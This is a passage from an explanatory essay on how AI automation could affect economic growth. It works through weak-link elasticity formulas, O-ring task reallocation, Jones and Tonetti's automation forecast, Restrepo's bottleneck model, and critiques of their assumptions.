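For larger shares, the result depends heavily on σ. If the work that now earns half of all income became unlimited in supply, output would double if σ = 0.5 but rise by only 26% if σ = 0.25. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an example from the published version of Jones's article. In that example, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives that figure when σ = 0.2.

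### Where the freed workers go

The formula leaves out the people and machines that used to do the automated work. If they move to other tasks and do them as well as those already there, the rest of the economy has 1/(1 − s) times as many inputs as before. Output then rises by that factor as well, for a total of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}\times\frac{1}{1-s}=\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

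| Work that becomes unlimited | σ | Gain if freed inputs stay idle | Gain if they all move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of income) | 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Software (2% of income) | 0.25 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Half of all work | 0.5 | 100% | 300% |
| Half of all work | 0.25 | 26% | 152% |

When σ is low, most of the gain comes from moving people, because the remaining work holds back output. The last column is an upper limit, since a programmer can't become a good nurse in a month and a data centre can't become a hospital. The true elasticity is uncertain, and the lower value here matches the estimate from GitHub developers only by coincidence.

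All these gains are level effects, though a large one could raise growth for decades. If AI gradually took over half of all work over 20 years, with σ = 0.25 and all displaced workers moving to the remaining work, it would add about 4.7 percentage points to annual growth. Growth would then return to its old rate.

Workers can also move their time between tasks within the same job. In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, one bad part can ruin an otherwise excellent product. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, whose qualities multiply together to give the quality of the output. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a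 manager who spends less time on scheduling.

Suppose a writer divides 10 hours equally between reporting, selecting, drafting and checking an article. For simplicity, assume that the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and that the quality of the article is the product of the four. If an AI system takes over the drafting and does it as well as the writer did, the writer can spend a third more time on each of the other tasks, which raises the quality of the article by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.4. Even if the AI system drafted only 42% as well as the writer, the article would be as good as before.

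If AI also takes over the checking at the writer's old standard, the article becomes four times as good as at the start. Handing over the selecting as well adds nothing, because the fourfold gain in reporting only equals the two earlier doublings combined. The value of automating a task therefore depends on which other tasks people still do. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that companies may have to automate several tasks together to benefit, even if the machines improve smoothly.

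Real gains would probably be smaller, since the tenth hour of reporting usually adds less than the first. If quality grew with the square root of time, handing the drafting to AI would make the article about 1.5 times as good. Either way, the writer still spends 10 hours on each article, so AI raises quality without raising the number of articles. This matters for forecasts of output, because a magazine that counted only the articles it published would find no gain.

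Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. They conclude that common measures of jobs' exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task, overstate how many workers AI will displace. Jones gives the example of radiologists, whose jobs include much more than reading scans. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, yet there are now more radiologists and they earn more.

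### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

Growth can stay high for longer if automation keeps spreading to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti model this process for the whole American economy. Their numbers have changed between drafts. Those below come from version 0.4 (29 March 2026), which they label preliminary.

Output in the model needs every one of a fixed set of tasks, with an elasticity of 0.3 between them. Either people or machines can do each task:

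$$Y_i=\psi_{ki}K_i+\psi_{\ell i}L_i$$

Here K_i and L_i are the machines and labour used for task i, and the ψ's measure how productive each is. A company switches a task from people to machines once machines become cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of switching, so the gain comes only later, because machines improve faster than people do.

To calibrate the model, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far companies had automated them in each decade. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In a typical year, machines took on 1.7% of the tasks people still did. Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines' productivity at a task rose at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. They estimate that at least 87% of the productivity growth after 1950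 would not have happened if automation had stopped spreading that year.

They call this measurement "heroic", and the results depend on it. If the true automation rate was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum difference between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

For the forecast, Jones and Tonetti add an equation for how research produces ideas:

$$\dot Q=\bar q\,R^{\lambda}Q^{\phi}$$

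Q is the stock of ideas, R is research spending, which is a fixed share of output, and q̄ is a constant. λ is set to 1 and φ to −2, so new ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. Ideas make machines more productive, so machines take over more tasks. Output rises, and so does research spending, which produces more ideas. This feedback speeds up growth, while the tasks that people still do hold it back.

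| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

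The first scenario treats AI as a continuation of past automation, and the second as a break from it. The equations, which contain no limits on land or energy, produce infinite income. This means growth keeps accelerating until the model no longer describes a possible economy.

Jones and Tonetti also consider three ways automation could end: machines eventually do everything, people always do 3% of the tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If people always do some tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which they assume is 0.5% a year. In the slower scenario, however, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years.

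Whether growth explodes in the case where the human share shrinks towards zero depends on a single number, which is roughly

$$\Phi\approx\frac{\hat\psi_\ell+\frac{x}{1-\sigma}}{g}$$

Here ψ̂_ℓ is the yearly improvement in people, x is the initial automation rate and g is the economy's initial growth, which Jones and Tonetti take as 3%. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at Φn/(1 − Φ) if Φ is below 1, where n is population growth. Φ is about 2 in the computer scenario and 0.95 in the private business scenario. With population growth of 1%, a Φ of 0.95 means growth would eventually reach 19% a year, though only in the very distant future.

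That second result is extremely sensitive to Φ. If Φ were 0.8, growth would settle at 4%, and if it were slightly above 1, growth would explode. A small error in the automation rate could change which of these outcomes occurs. The forecast for 2075 is much less sensitive, because growth changes very slowly in either direction when Φ is near 1.

The drafts differ mainly in how soon growth speeds up. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, reports that explosive growth would arrive after a 75-year delay. In Jones's fast scenario, growth in 2040 was nearly 10% a year in the March version and 13% by May. Weak links delay the acceleration in every version, but the particular year deserves little weight.

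### Does AI have to produce ideas?

Jones and Tonetti's forecast depends on AI automating research as well as production. If AI only wrote software and articles, it would raise the level of output, but growth would then return to its old rate. Even an unlimited supply of 95% of the economy's work would raise output only 3.6-fold if σ = 0.3 and other inputs stayed fixed. After that, growth would depend on how fast people improved at the remaining 5%.

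Automating part of research isn't enough either. Jones points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He writes in his abstract that faster growth requires machines to take over "the vast majority of the weak links". However, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a review of research on AI and growth, describes another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

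*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) shows that automating production alone could have a lasting effect on growth, but only if AI can do all the essential work. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as literature, design and customer support, doesn't have to expand. People would miss it, but they wouldn't treat a shortage as a crisis.

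Restrepo makes two assumptions. With enough computing power, AI can do any job, including physical work through machines, and computing power grows without limit. Under these assumptions, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, although people may do some of it too. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

$$Y=A\,(Q+H)$$

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace people's work, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. People's work now adds to that of machines instead of limiting it. Suppose Q and H both start at 100 and computing power doubles every year. The total goes from 200 to 300, 500 and then 900, so yearly growth rises from 50% to 67% and 80%. As people's share becomes tiny, output comes to grow at the same rate as computing power.

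AI doesn't have to do any science for this result, but science would speed growth up. If AI also does all scientific work, Restrepo finds that growth in output approaches

$$g_Y=g_Q\left(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

where g_Q is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With computing power growing at 20% a year and β = 2, output grows at 30% a year. Growth doesn't explode, because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. In Jones and Tonetti's model, higher output pays for more machines as well as more research, which is why their growth can keep accelerating.

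| What AI does | Effect on output | Does AI have to produce ideas? |
|---|---|---|
| All software work | One-off rise of 0.7% to 4.1% in the examples above | No |
| Half of all work | One-off rise of 26% to 300% in the examples above | No |
| All bottleneck production (Restrepo) | Growth at the rate of computing power | No, if computing power keeps growing |
| All production and science (Restrepo) | Growth faster than computing power | Yes |
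| A growing share of production and research (Jones and Tonetti) | Accelerating growth, possibly an explosion | Yes |

In Jones and Tonetti's model every task is essential, so if people had to write all articles, the whole economy would eventually slow down. But if literature and journalism are supplementary, the rest of the economy could grow with computing power while editors still spent an hour on each article. We could then infer very little from the economy's growth rate about how many articles people could produce.

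Restrepo's assumption about computing power may be too generous. In *Discussion*, a response to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that annual improvement in the value for money of ordinary processors slowed from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. Those figures are old and leave out AI chips. The more recent *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But much of that growth came from companies spending a larger share of their money on chips, and they can't raise that share forever. Restrepo's result is therefore not a reason to expect output to grow 2.5-fold a year soon.

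Thompson and colleagues add that rare minerals and other scarce materials could limit growth even if AI did all the work. Automation may also stay too expensive to use for a long time. One analysis they cite found that people would remain cheaper for decades for some of the work computer vision systems could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. However, they show that if the economy can keep growing by expanding only some kinds of work, AI needs to master only those.

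### Could growth speed up sooner?

A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor, responding to a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The prediction assumes that by around 2030 robots can do general physical work about as well as a typical person. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people might keep some work for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. The post also predicts that by about 2030 AI will do better than people at any such task that growth requires.

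Ten years of 30% annual growth would multiply output by nearly 14. By the weak-link formulas, with σ = 0.3 and freed inputs left idle, AI would have to supply unlimited amounts of work that now earns 99.8% of all income. If the freed people and machines all moved to other work and did it equally well, 84% would be enough. Both figures are far above the share of income that goes to cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at about a third. So AI that works only through a computer couldn't produce that growth by taking over existing work, but AI with capable robots might.

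The evidence that such robots will arrive by 2030 is weaker than the argument about what they would do. The blog takes METR's chart of the computer tasks that models can complete and extends it to physical work. It also fairly points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before most of the recent progress. Jones gives self-driving cars as an example of slow progress, because more than 20 years have passed since the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge. Even after the first robot worked well, companies would have to build enormous numbers of them.

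Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity would stop mattering once human labour was no longer the bottleneck. That seems too strong, because a low elasticity would limit output just as much if energy were the scarce input, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a different objection to an earlier draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper. In their model, new ideas raise machines' productivity at every task in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would direct research at whichever tasks were holding them back. If human editors became the main cost of publishing, for example, developers would have a strong reason to work on AI editors. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives this objection some theoretical support. In its model, when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, machines' productivity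 at the next task to automate keeps pace with their productivity at the tasks they already do. Machines therefore end up doing almost everything, although this is a long-run result and the model does not predict when it would happen.

Between 1950 and 2023, however, companies had the same reason to work on their slowest tasks, and the automation rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate already includes whatever those companies achieved. Coey's objection should change the forecast only if AI makes it easier to direct research at a bottleneck. That is plausible, but no one has yet measured it.

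Companies can also reorganize work to avoid a slow step. The chains that Demirer and colleagues describe, for example, need only one human check at the end. Any productivity gain from a longer chain is still a one-time rise in the level of output, and the check still takes someone's time. If verification is the only human task left, output can grow only as fast as the time for each check falls.

New goods might help more, because people could buy goods that need little human work instead of goods that need a lot. If buyers switched readily enough, the elasticity would rise above 1 and the ceiling in the weak-link formula would disappear. Jones and Tonetti leave new tasks out of their model because, when every task is essential, a new one is another weak link. They treat inventions as better ways of doing old tasks, so a satellite-guided tractor is a new way to till the soil. They also tried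 adding new goods made by new tasks, and report that many of the model's predictions stayed the same.

History gives little reason to expect new goods alone to speed up growth. As Conversable Economist notes, average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electric light, cars, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Thompson and colleagues also point out that as people get richer, they spend a larger share of their money on health care and education, which both take many hours of human work. The record isn't conclusive, because none of those earlier inventions could learn to do most human jobs. GDP also leaves out much of the benefit people get from free or homemade goods, such as Karpathy's dashboards.

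Coey also suggests adding digital workers, a stock of AI labour that grows by its own rules. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can already replace people completely at a task, so digital workers would behave much like better machines. They would speed up growth if they multiplied faster than other machines, but they wouldn't remove weak links at tasks they couldn't do.

The other suggestion is that AI could make people better at the tasks they keep. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines take over tasks without helping people with the rest, and that people improve at a task by only 0.5% a year, a figure they chose "via introspection". Coey points out that much current use of AI is joint work. Allowing for this may be the most important change to their assumptions, because if some tasks always need people, the 0.5% sets the long-run growth rate. At that rate, an article that takes 60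 minutes of human time would still take 57 after ten years. If AI made editors 10% more productive every year, the article would take 23 minutes after ten years, and the number of articles would keep growing as long as the editors kept improving.
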